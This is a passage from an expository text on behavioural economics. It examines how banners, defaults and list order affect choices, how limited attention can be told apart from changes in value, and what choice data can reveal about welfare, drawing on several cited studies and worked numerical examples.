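A banner on one product may also stop a shopper from noticing another. Suppose a web page lists four cameras in the order d, b, a, c, and she considers only three, starting with any that have a banner and then going down the page. She likes a best, then b, then d, then c.

| Situation | Cameras she considers | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing marked | d, b, a | a |
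| c marked | c, d, b | b |
| c marked, d sold out | c, b, a | a |
| c and a marked | c, a, d | a |

When c is marked, she switches from a to b, although she doesn't choose c. She would switch back if c were unmarked, which violates IIFA. The model with boosts can't produce this switch, because a and b are unmarked in both frames. Their values therefore stay the same, and each would have to be worth more than the other.

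Limited attention could explain the switch, but the mark on c could also have lowered the value of a through regret or doubt, as with the insurer's highlighted policy and the "best-seller" label. The third row helps to separate these explanations. If regret or doubt had lowered the value of a, she would have one ranking of the four cameras whenever c was marked, and removing d, which she didn't choose, could not move her from b to a. It does move her, because it makes room for a among the cameras she considers. IIA therefore fails within a single frame, as it did for Salant and Rubinstein's person who considers two options and switches from y to z when x disappears.

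Attention can also spread from one option to another. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) studies how options that people can see but can't choose lead them, by association, to notice available ones. Marks might work the same way. If a banner on c reminds a shopper of b, which is from the same maker and better than a, she will switch from a to b. IIFA fails again, but removing d would now make no difference.

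The last row of the table shows a limit of the test in the previous section. Marking a as well as c makes the shopper choose a again, as a boost would, but only because a regains its place. If marking an option makes someone choose it again, an observer should check IIFA before concluding that the mark raises the option's value.

### Marks that work like shelves

Under the frame-based rule, a person notices either all or none of the options presented in the same way. Suppose shoppers prefer x to y and y to z, and notice plain options with probability 0.5 and marked ones with probability 0.8. The shop has already marked x and now marks y too. The table compares this rule with one in which shoppers notice each option independently.

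| | x | y | z | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-based rule, x marked | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Frame-based rule, x and y marked | 80% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Independent attention, x marked | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent attention, x and y marked | 80% | 16% | 2% | 2% |

Marking y as well as x cuts sales of y from 10% to zero, as in the earlier example with two options. The 10% who notice only the plain options now buy z, which nobody bought when y was also plain.

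Frame-dependent utility rules out both changes. Marking y can't lower its value, so it can't reduce its share. By F-Regularity, marking y also can't raise the share of z, which has no mark in either frame. The independent rule satisfies both restrictions, because its marks only add to what each shopper notices. The test doesn't need much data. If y still had a 10% share after the shop marked it, the chance that none of 100 shoppers would buy it is about 1 in 38,000.

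### How much limited attention can explain

A failure of IIA within a frame excludes boosts, but it doesn't identify how the shopper chose. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, prove that several models describing quite different ways of choosing, including shortlisting and Yildiz's list, are equivalent to special cases of choice with an attention filter. Attention filters can explain any choices from three options. With four, they can still explain 324 of 864 possible patterns, counting patterns that differ only in the options' names as one.

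Different accounts can produce the same choices. The shopper in the earlier example, who shortlists phones by battery and then picks the best camera, takes A from {A, B}, B from {B, C}, C from {A, C}, and C from all three. The pension employee, who gives a bonus to her current favourite, makes the same choices, with x, y and z in place of A, B and C. So does someone who likes B best, then C, then A, but overlooks B whenever A is available.

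An observer can separate the three accounts by changing the presentation. If the catalogue describes the camera first, the shortlister keeps all three phones, because they are all within 3 points of the best on camera, and then takes A for its battery. If the employee reads the funds in reverse, she takes y instead of x from {x, y}. The person who overlooks B makes the same choices as before, unless the new presentation also changes what she overlooks. An observer can run these tests only when the presentation sets the order, not when the person orders the options or features mentally.

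### Two experiments with defaults

*Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias* (Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu, 2016) tests attention and preference separately, with a default lottery as the frame. In its model, a person always notices the default but may overlook other options in a large menu. The default may also make her unwilling to choose certain options, for example because she would lose something by switching.

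If people notice everything, their choices satisfy IIA as long as the default stays the same. If the default affects only attention, it can lead people to choose it, but anyone who doesn't must choose what she would have chosen without a default.

In the first experiment, participants chose from two menus. The small menu had a default lottery and one alternative, and the large menu added 18 lotteries, each clearly worse than one of those two. Of the 66 participants with usable choices, 39 were consistent. Another 19 took the alternative from the small menu but the default from the large one. Only 4 did the opposite, and the other 4 chose one of the worse lotteries. If the inconsistent choices had been random, switches in each direction should have been about equally common. The result fits the idea that attention becomes scarcer in larger menus, but people may also have kept the default to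 avoid a difficult choice.

The second experiment offered $6 for certain, a mild gamble (equal chances of $4 and $9) and a riskier one (an 80% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of $20). The riskier gamble was chosen by 4 of 23 people when there was no default, and by 16 of 32 other people when the mild gamble was the default.

This contradicts accounts in which the default only attracts attention or in which people keep it just to avoid deciding. It also contradicts frame-dependent utility, since raising the utility of the mild gamble can't increase the share of people choosing the riskier one. Dean and colleagues suggest that the default made some people unwilling to take the certain $6. However, the groups were small, and participants had picked the default themselves in an earlier round, from a menu in which the other lotteries were much worse.

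Choices alone can't show that these people rejected the $6 instead of overlooking it. *Reference Dependence and Random Attention* (2021) lets a default change which other options people notice, and a model of that kind could also produce the switch. Overlooking one of only three lotteries seems unlikely, but that judgement relies on the setting. Dean and colleagues warn that a model would have very little predictive power if the attention set could vary freely with both the menu and the default.

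### Changing the order

Changing the order of attributes doesn't mark or unmark any option, so IIFA doesn't restrict choices across orders. The test is to change the order and see whether the choice reverses. A shopper who buys phone A when the catalogue starts with the battery and phone B when it starts with the camera contradicts any model in which only marks on options matter. A modeller could call the camera-first order a mark on B, but only after learning that B gained from it.

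A reversal can occur because the first attribute gets more weight or because the shopper stops reading after it. Improving the second attribute can distinguish the two. When the battery is listed first, a shopper who gives it a weight of 0.6 and the camera 0.4 values A at 7.0. If B's camera score rises from 7 to 12, she values B at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.8 and switches to B. A shopper who reads only about the battery still buys A.

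First place on a list could count as a mark, but a bonus for it can't explain every effect of order. Suppose an agent lists four flats worth 4, 7, 9 and 6, and a tenant takes the first one worth at least 7. He takes the second flat, but if the agent swaps the second and third, he takes the one worth 9. The same flat comes first on both lists, so a first-place bonus can't explain the change. Bonuses for every position could, as long as second place is worth over 2 more than third. If the third flat on the original list were then worth 20, the bonus would no longer be enough, but the tenant would still take the second flat because he stops before seeing the third.

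The same approach works for banners. If a shopper overlooks an unmarked camera, a price cut won't make her buy it, but if she notices it and prefers another camera, a large enough cut will. The shop has to display the new price no more prominently than the old one, or the display becomes a new frame.

### Measuring attention and value together

*Computational mechanisms for context-based behavioral interventions* (Zhao, Coady and Bhatia, 2022) uses response times as well as choices to study 19 changes in presentation, including defaults and recommendations. Over 1,200 participants chose between pairs of restaurants or health insurance plans, making 160 choices under the normal presentation and 160 under a changed one.

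The researchers fitted the drift diffusion model, which Fisher also used. In this model, a frame can start the running total closer to an option's barrier, or make the total drift towards that barrier during the decision. Suppose the barriers are at +10 and −10 and the random part of each step has a standard deviation of 1. Starting at +2 with no drift, or at 0 with an upward drift of 0.02 per step, leads to the upper option about 60% of the time. With the shifted start, choosing the upper option takes about 85 steps on average and choosing the lower one takes 112. With the drift, each takes about 99. Response times can therefore distinguish two effects that produce nearly the same choice frequencies.

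Defaults gave options a mild head start but did not affect the drift. An orange box around an option had a similar but weaker effect. When participants learned that the box marked the more popular option, or the one the experimenters recommended, it produced the largest head starts and also a strong drift. The box therefore changed how people evaluated an option only when it had a meaning. This supports the view that recommendations change an option's value, but they may do so by giving people information, since the researchers had identified the popular options in a pilot study. Zhao and colleagues also point out that people making a single, unfamiliar choice may not show the head starts that appeared over hundreds of trials.

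Both options were on the screen throughout, so this experiment can't show whether a default or a recommendation makes people notice an option they would have missed. Eye-tracking comes closer to measuring attention, although a person may look at both options and still look longer at one. Fehr (2020) described experiments in which wording a sure option as a gain instead of a loss led people to look at it more and choose it more often. Another experiment manipulated attention directly and confirmed that it affected choices. But the estimated model also needed a more sharply curved utility function in the gain frame, so attention did not remove the need for the change in value that prospect theory assumes. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, trace the larger framing effects under time pressure to what people look at early in the decision.

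To divide a framing effect between attention and value, we need to know how looking affects choice. Leading models assume that people discount the value of the option they are not looking at. Suppose two options are each worth 10 and the discount is one half. The person compares 10 with 5 and leans towards the option she is looking at. If both are worth −10, she compares −10 with −5 and should lean towards the other one. Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026) tested this in two eye-tracking experiments with risky gains and losses, and found no such reversal. If looking doesn't work by discounting, estimates that rely on the discount, possibly including Fehr's, may overstate or understate how much of a framing effect comes from value.

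Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the values themselves. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, induced preferences in participants, so he knew how much each attribute should matter to them. He then told some of them the value of a desirable attribute. Although they already knew it and he made clear that he had assigned the message at random, it greatly increased their attention to that attribute. Estimating their preferences from how their choices responded would give a biased answer. Neither the values nor the participants' information had changed, so this is good evidence that attention alone can produce what looks like a boost.

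### Accounts and patterns

In the table, "Yes" means an account allows the pattern, and a dash means the pattern doesn't apply. The frame-based rule is assumed to use a ranking without cycles.

| Account | Unmarking an unchosen option changes the choice | Marking the usual favourite wins a shopper back | Marking an option lowers its own sales | Removing an unchosen option changes the choice within one frame | Reordering changes the choice |
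|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks boost utility | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Marks add to a fixed set of noticed options | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shopper considers a fixed number of options, marked ones first, then in page order | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frame-based rule | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Default makes people unwilling to take some options | Yes | – | No | No | No |
| Attribute weights depend on position | – | – | – | No | Yes |
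| Shortlist on the first attribute | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| First acceptable option on a list | – | – | – | No | Yes |
| Bonus for the current favourite on a list | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |

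## What data does each model need, and can it recover what people want?

An online shop that sells ten products can put banners on any set of them, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 frames. The number of frames the shop has to try depends on the model, and on whether the shop wants to test the model or just estimate it, assuming it is correct.

| Model and purpose | What varies | What the observer records | Conditions |
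|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-dependent random utility, full test | Every set of marks | Market shares | 1,024 |
| Frame-dependent utility, full test | Sets of up to three marks | One person's choices | 176 |
| F-Luce, test of the axioms | Sets of up to two marks | Market shares | 56 |
| F-Luce, estimates | No marks, then each product marked alone | Market shares | 11 |
| Independent attention, estimates | The full menu, and each menu with one product missing | Shares, including "nothing" | 11 |
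| Considering the first n options, estimates | Every pair of products, with n = 1 and n = 2 | One person's choices | 90 |
| Current favourite on a list, estimates | Every pair of products, in both orders | One person's choices | 90 |
| Choice from a list of all ten, no model | The order of the products | Choices or shares | 3,628,800 |
| Five attributes per product, no model | The order of the attributes | Choices or shares | 120 |
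| Five attributes, weights that depend on position | Two orders that move every attribute | How people trade off the attributes | 2 |

Of the 176 frames, one has no marks, 10 have one, 45 have two and 120 have three. The F-Luce axioms don't need the frames with three marks.

F-Luce needs fewer than 11 frames, since Cheung and Masatlioglu don't require the shop to mark products one at a time. With ten products, three frames are enough: one with no marks, one that marks five products and one that marks the other five. Each frame gives nine independent numbers, because the ten shares add up to 100%, so three frames give 27. The model has 19 unknowns (ten weights and ten boosts, minus one because the scale is arbitrary), which leaves eight numbers for checking it. But each product is marked in only one frame, so the shop can't check whether a product's boost depends on which other products are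 marked.

The full test of frame-dependent random utility is impractical for ten products, even if the shop can run every frame. Suppose 1,000 shoppers see each frame and each product has about 10% of the market. The longest sums in the test combine 512 shares, so their standard error is about 21 percentage points, even with more than a million shoppers in total. The shop would do better to check sums over four frames, since one negative sum is enough to refute the model.

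The small amounts of data in the table are enough only if the models are right. For example, an observer can use ninety pairs to predict a person's choice from any list only if that person does go down the list keeping one favourite.

### Desire and perception

Even a record of every choice from every menu would not show why a person's choices vary. Block and Marschak noticed this problem around 1960, when they devised their test of random utility. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, quotes their example of a man who sometimes chooses a and sometimes b. He may find it hard to perceive the differences between them, or he may perceive them perfectly and like both about equally. Block and Marschak called these two causes "perceptibility" and "desirability", and thought that separating them might matter for predicting what he would do if one changed and the other stayed the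 same. A clearer label, for example, changes perceptibility but not desirability. Caplin argues that economists need richer data to separate the two causes, and that for decades they did little to collect it.

The richer data he favours are *state-dependent stochastic choice data*, which record how often people choose each action in each state of the world. Suppose an insurer sells plans A and B, and each is the better plan for half of its customers. The insurer tries two page layouts:

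| | Choose A when A is better | Choose A when B is better | Choose A overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layout | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second layout | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Ordinary choice data contain only the last column, where the two layouts look the same. The other columns show that customers usually find the better plan with the second layout but do no better than chance with the first. If the insurer assigned the layouts at random, indifference can't explain the 50% in the first row, because similar customers cared about the difference when they could see it. Caplin and Martin need this kind of data to rank two wordings by how well off people are with each.

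Caplin also separates the action, such as "choose the top row", from the prize that the top row contains, as in his list experiments with Martin. To use such data, the observer has to know which option is better in each state. An experimenter who sets the prizes knows this, but a shop usually doesn't.

Researchers can also study perception more directly by asking people what they believe, timing their decisions, or recording what they look at. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) cites eye-tracking experiments by Thomas, Molter and Krajbich, which found that people look at more options when the menu is larger, but are less likely to look at any particular one. For example, someone might look at three options out of four but only five out of ten. In the eye-tracking study that Fehr described, the gain wording that drew people's eyes to the sure option also led them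 to decide faster, as the attentional drift diffusion model predicts. A model that has to predict looks, choices and response times together is less likely to fit the data by accident.

### Estimating attention from ordinary choices

Few shops can track their customers' eyes. *Attention Overload* uses only menus and market shares, and builds on the eye-tracking result. It assumes that adding options to a menu never makes people more likely to notice an option that was already there. Salant and Rubinstein's person who considers the first n options behaves this way if n stays the same. Everyone has the same ranking and takes the best option they notice. The paper gives these shares as an example:

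| Menu | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d} | 5% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| {a, b, c} | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| {b, c, d} | – | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| {a, b} | 90% | 10% | – | – |

In {a, b, c}, 20% of people choose b, so at least 20% notice it there, and at least 20% must also notice it in {a, b}. Only 10% choose b from {a, b}, so some people notice b but choose a, which means that a is better than b. At least 75% notice d in {b, c, d}, but nobody chooses it, so they all choose something better. Since 70% of people choose b and 30% choose c, neither group alone could include everyone who notices d, so both b and c are better than d. At least 10% notice c in {a, b, c} and nobody chooses it, so a or b is better than c. Since a is better than b, a must be better than c.

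The best product, a, therefore has 5% of the market when all four are on sale, and the worst, d, has 75%. The observer can also set limits on how many people notice each product in the full menu. Everyone who notices a takes it, so exactly 5% notice it. Between 10% and 25% notice b, and the same range applies to c. At least 75% notice d.

Suppose an observer can't tell whether b is better than c, and then sees that 70% of people choose b from {b, c}. Those people may all have noticed only b. But if he assumes that at most 60% of people notice only b, some must have chosen it after noticing both, so b is better. The 60% is his own judgement, and with a limit of 70% or more he would learn nothing.

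Cattaneo and colleagues had earlier assumed instead that removing an option never makes people less likely to consider exactly a given set of the remaining options. The two assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same fall in an option's share. In Osborne and Rubinstein's camera experiment, B's share was 68% when the inferior camera C was on offer and 52% when it wasn't. Under the earlier assumption, people prefer B to C. Under attention overload, they prefer A to B. If B were better than A, everyone who noticed B would choose it, so only 52% would have noticed it without C, and adding C couldn't raise that to 68%. Both inferences require everyone to rank the cameras the same way, which is doubtful when one camera has the better rating and the other has more megapixels.

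Assuming too much about attention can lead to confident but wrong conclusions. In an example from the 2020 paper, a customer prefers c to a and a to b. She shops on two search engines and three devices, which show her different numbers of products.

| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| {a, b} | 85% | 15% | – |
| {a, c} | 15% | – | 85% |
| {b, c} | – | 30% | 70% |

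Logit attention, which gives every possible consideration set a weight, fits these shares exactly, but only if c is her least favourite. Under the weaker assumption, the observer correctly infers that she prefers a to b, because a's share falls from 50% to 15% when b is removed, but infers nothing about c.

*Attention Overload* also allows tastes to differ between people, provided that the observer knows the order of the list and people read down it. The paper applies this version to an experiment by Wang and Zhu on ways of travelling, in which participants ranked the options after choosing. The estimation did not use these rankings, but for each of the six pairs of options, the estimated share of people who preferred one to the other was statistically compatible with them.

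All these methods need the menu to vary, so a shop that always sells the same ten products and only moves its banners can't use them. A shop that varies both its products and its banners can estimate the ranking separately for each banner arrangement and check whether it stays the same, as Aguiar and his co-authors did for each level of difficulty in their lotteries.

### When each person sees only one frame

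In most real data, each person makes one choice under one frame. Showing everyone both frames doesn't always help, because the order in which people see the frames can itself affect their choices. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what a researcher can still learn when there are two options and two frames. The figures below come from the working paper version, *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018). They make four assumptions:

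- What a person prefers doesn't depend on the frame.
- Which frame a person sees has nothing to do with how she would choose, as when a researcher assigns frames at random.
- Someone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- If the frame changes anyone's choice, it pushes them all in the same direction.

In their hypothetical example, a company asks customers for permission to use their data. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. When they have to opt out, 65% do. By the last assumption, anyone who opts in would also have given permission under the other policy, so these 40% want to share their data. Similarly, the 35% who opt out would also have refused if they had to opt in. The default therefore makes no difference to 75% of customers, and 40/75 ≈ 53% of these want to share.

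The other 25% follow the default, and their choices don't show what they want. So the proportion of all customers who want to share their data could be between 40% and 65%.

The last assumption fails if some customers do the opposite of the default. If 10% do, they are among both the 40% who opt in and the 35% who opt out, so only 30% really want to share and 25% really don't. Among customers whose choice doesn't depend on the default, the share in favour would then be 30/55 ≈ 55% instead of the estimated 53%. Customers who do the opposite of the default add equally to both sides and so pull the estimate towards a half. The researcher can therefore treat an estimate above a half as a minimum.

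Goldin and Reck apply the method to an American firm that changed its pension plan in April 1998, using data that Madrian and Shea first studied. When new employees had to opt in, 49.1% enrolled. When the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, 85.9% stayed in and 14.1% opted out. The default therefore made no difference to 49.1 + 14.1 = 63.2% of employees, and 49.1/63.2 = 77.7% of these preferred to enrol.

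What the researcher can conclude about all employees depends on what he assumes about the rest.

| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some employees may do the opposite of the default | At least 35.0% |
| Nobody does the opposite of the default | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| In addition, those who follow the default are no keener to enrol than the others | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| In addition, employees with the same pay, age, sex and race are equally keen, whether or not they follow the default | 75.0% |
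| Employees follow the default when they have too little to gain from making a choice | 69.2% |

The data partly support the third row. In groups of employees where fewer people followed the default, a larger share of those who didn't follow it preferred to enrol. In both of the last two rows, those who follow the default are less keen to enrol than the others, but the estimated share of default followers who prefer to enrol is 71% and 56% respectively.

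The researcher can learn more if something changes how many people follow the default without changing what they want. Suppose the company in the first example tries a simpler form, and permission rises from 40% to 45% when customers opt in and falls from 65% to 50% when they opt out. The default then matters to only 5% of customers, instead of 25%. Since permission under opt-in rose by 5 percentage points, a quarter of the 20% who stopped following the default want to share. Between 45% and 50% of all customers must therefore want to share, so the 65% permission rate under opt-out with the old form was an overstatement.

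The third assumption is the most doubtful in the pension case. If people undervalue their own future, some will refuse the pension under both policies and regret it, and the method will count refusal as their preference. Most of the youngest and lowest-paid employees who didn't follow the default chose not to enrol, which could be a sign that they undervalued their future. But employees kept the firm's contributions only if they stayed two years, and Goldin and Reck found that groups less keen to enrol were also more likely to leave before then. Differences in how long employees expected to stay may therefore explain much of the pattern.

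The method also works for marks. In Cheung and Masatlioglu's two-option example, 10% of shoppers always choose a, 30% always choose b, and the other 60% choose the marked option when only one is marked, so anywhere from 10% to 70% of shoppers may prefer a. When neither option was marked, 60% chose a, but this is the share who prefer a only if people choose what they want when nothing is marked.

### Which choices should count?

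Bernheim and Rangel count the choices made in every frame. They rank x above y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, in any frame. This ranking never overrules a choice she makes consistently, and it doesn't require a theory of how frames work, but it gives no guidance about choices that change with the frame. Among the three pension funds, it ranks z above x and leaves the other pairs unranked. Observing more frames can only remove comparisons, and in Salant and Rubinstein's advertising example none remain, because enough adverts can make a person choose any product.

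Bernheim and Rangel allow a planner to discard choices he has reason to think are mistakes. Goldin and Reck point out that this works only if he can identify a frame in which people choose what they prefer. A price label that shows the tax may be such a frame, but there is seldom a reason to trust one default over another.

Rubinstein and Salant object to equating choice with well-being. They imagine a person whose happiness we could measure and who, because of some fault in how he makes decisions, always picks the option that makes him least happy. His choices satisfy IIA and no frame affects them, so Bernheim and Rangel's relation would rank the options in reverse order of how happy they make him. The example is extreme, but it shows that consistency is not evidence of good judgement. Goldin and Reck's third assumption faces the same objection.

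Rubinstein and Salant also argue that economists already rely on preferences that no choice reveals. Suppose two people would both rather meet at the beach than at the museum, but would rather meet anywhere than miss each other. An observer can learn from each person's choices that he wants to go where the other goes, but not that he prefers meeting at the beach to meeting at the museum, because each person controls only his own movements. Yet economists rely on that preference when they call meeting at the museum inefficient. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that the observer should model how a person chooses and then work out what the choices reveal under that model.

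If people can influence their own frames, a person's choices may mislead us about what she wants, even if they are consistent and she knows her own mind. In Dalton and Ghosal's model, people have preferences over pairs of an action and a frame. Suppose a modest job lowers a person's aspirations, an ambitious job raises them, and her satisfaction is as follows.

| | Low aspirations | High aspirations |
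|---|---|---|
| Modest job | 4 | 1 |
| Ambitious job | 5 | 3 |

Whatever her aspirations are now, she prefers the ambitious job, so Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks it higher. But once she has it, her aspirations rise and her satisfaction is 3, whereas it would be 4 in the modest job with the low aspirations that go with it. If a planner lowered her aspirations, the effect wouldn't last, because she would still take the ambitious job and they would rise again. Changing the frame works when a person is stuck in one self-sustaining outcome and a better one exists. Otherwise, Dalton and Ghosal suggest helping people foresee how their actions will change their aspirations. Their argument requires comparing satisfaction across frames, here 4 with 3, and her job choices don't reveal that comparison when she takes her aspirations as given.

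Benkert and Netzer, in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, ask what a planner must know to choose a frame on someone's behalf. Goldin and Reck cite them for the point that even a complete model of how a person chooses may not reveal what she prefers. For example, suppose the flats are worth 4, 7, 9 and 6 to the tenant, and he accepts the first one worth at least 7. A planner who knows that he chooses this way and has seen his choice from every possible list can identify the two acceptable flats but not which of them is worth 9, and so doesn't know which to list first. If the person instead considers only the first n options and the planner can observe n, her choices from pairs reveal her whole ranking, and the planner should help her consider every option.

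### One banner, two verdicts

A planner who knows only that a banner increases a product's sales can't tell whether the banner helps buyers. Suppose a shop with 100 visitors tries a product at three prices, with and without a banner.

| Price | Buyers without the banner | Buyers with the banner |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 40 | 80 |
| $6 | 20 | 40 |
| $8 | 10 | 20 |

One explanation is that the banner makes everyone value the product at $2 more than it is really worth to them. This fits the sales data, because sales with the banner are the same as sales without it at a price $2 lower. Another explanation is that only half of visitors notice the product without the banner, but everyone notices it with the banner. This also fits, because the banner doubles sales at every price.

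At $6, the banner brings in 20 extra buyers. If the banner inflates the product's perceived value, the product is worth only $4 to $6 to these buyers, so they all overpay. If demand also doubles smoothly between the prices in the table, they lose about $22 in total. If the banner instead attracts attention, these 20 people would have bought the product without it had they noticed the product. The product is worth more than $6 to each of them, and if sales keep halving with every further $2, they gain about $58 in total. A planner who believed the first explanation would ban the banner, while one who believed the second might require it.

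Bernheim and Rangel's relation doesn't decide between the two explanations, since these 20 people buy the product in one frame and not in the other. Goldin and Reck give a formula for the welfare effect of changing a frame, but the planner must supply the demand curve that would exist without framing effects. This is the curve without the banner under the first explanation and the curve with the banner under the second. The formula also assumes that the people who buy without the banner are those who value the product most. If half of the visitors miss the banner by chance, this assumption is false, and the formula would put the gain at about $18 instead of $58.

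A fourth price would separate the two explanations. If the banner adds $2 to the product's value, 80 people should buy at $2 without the banner, the same number as at $4 with it. If only half of the visitors notice the product without the banner, no more than about 50 can buy it, however low the price.
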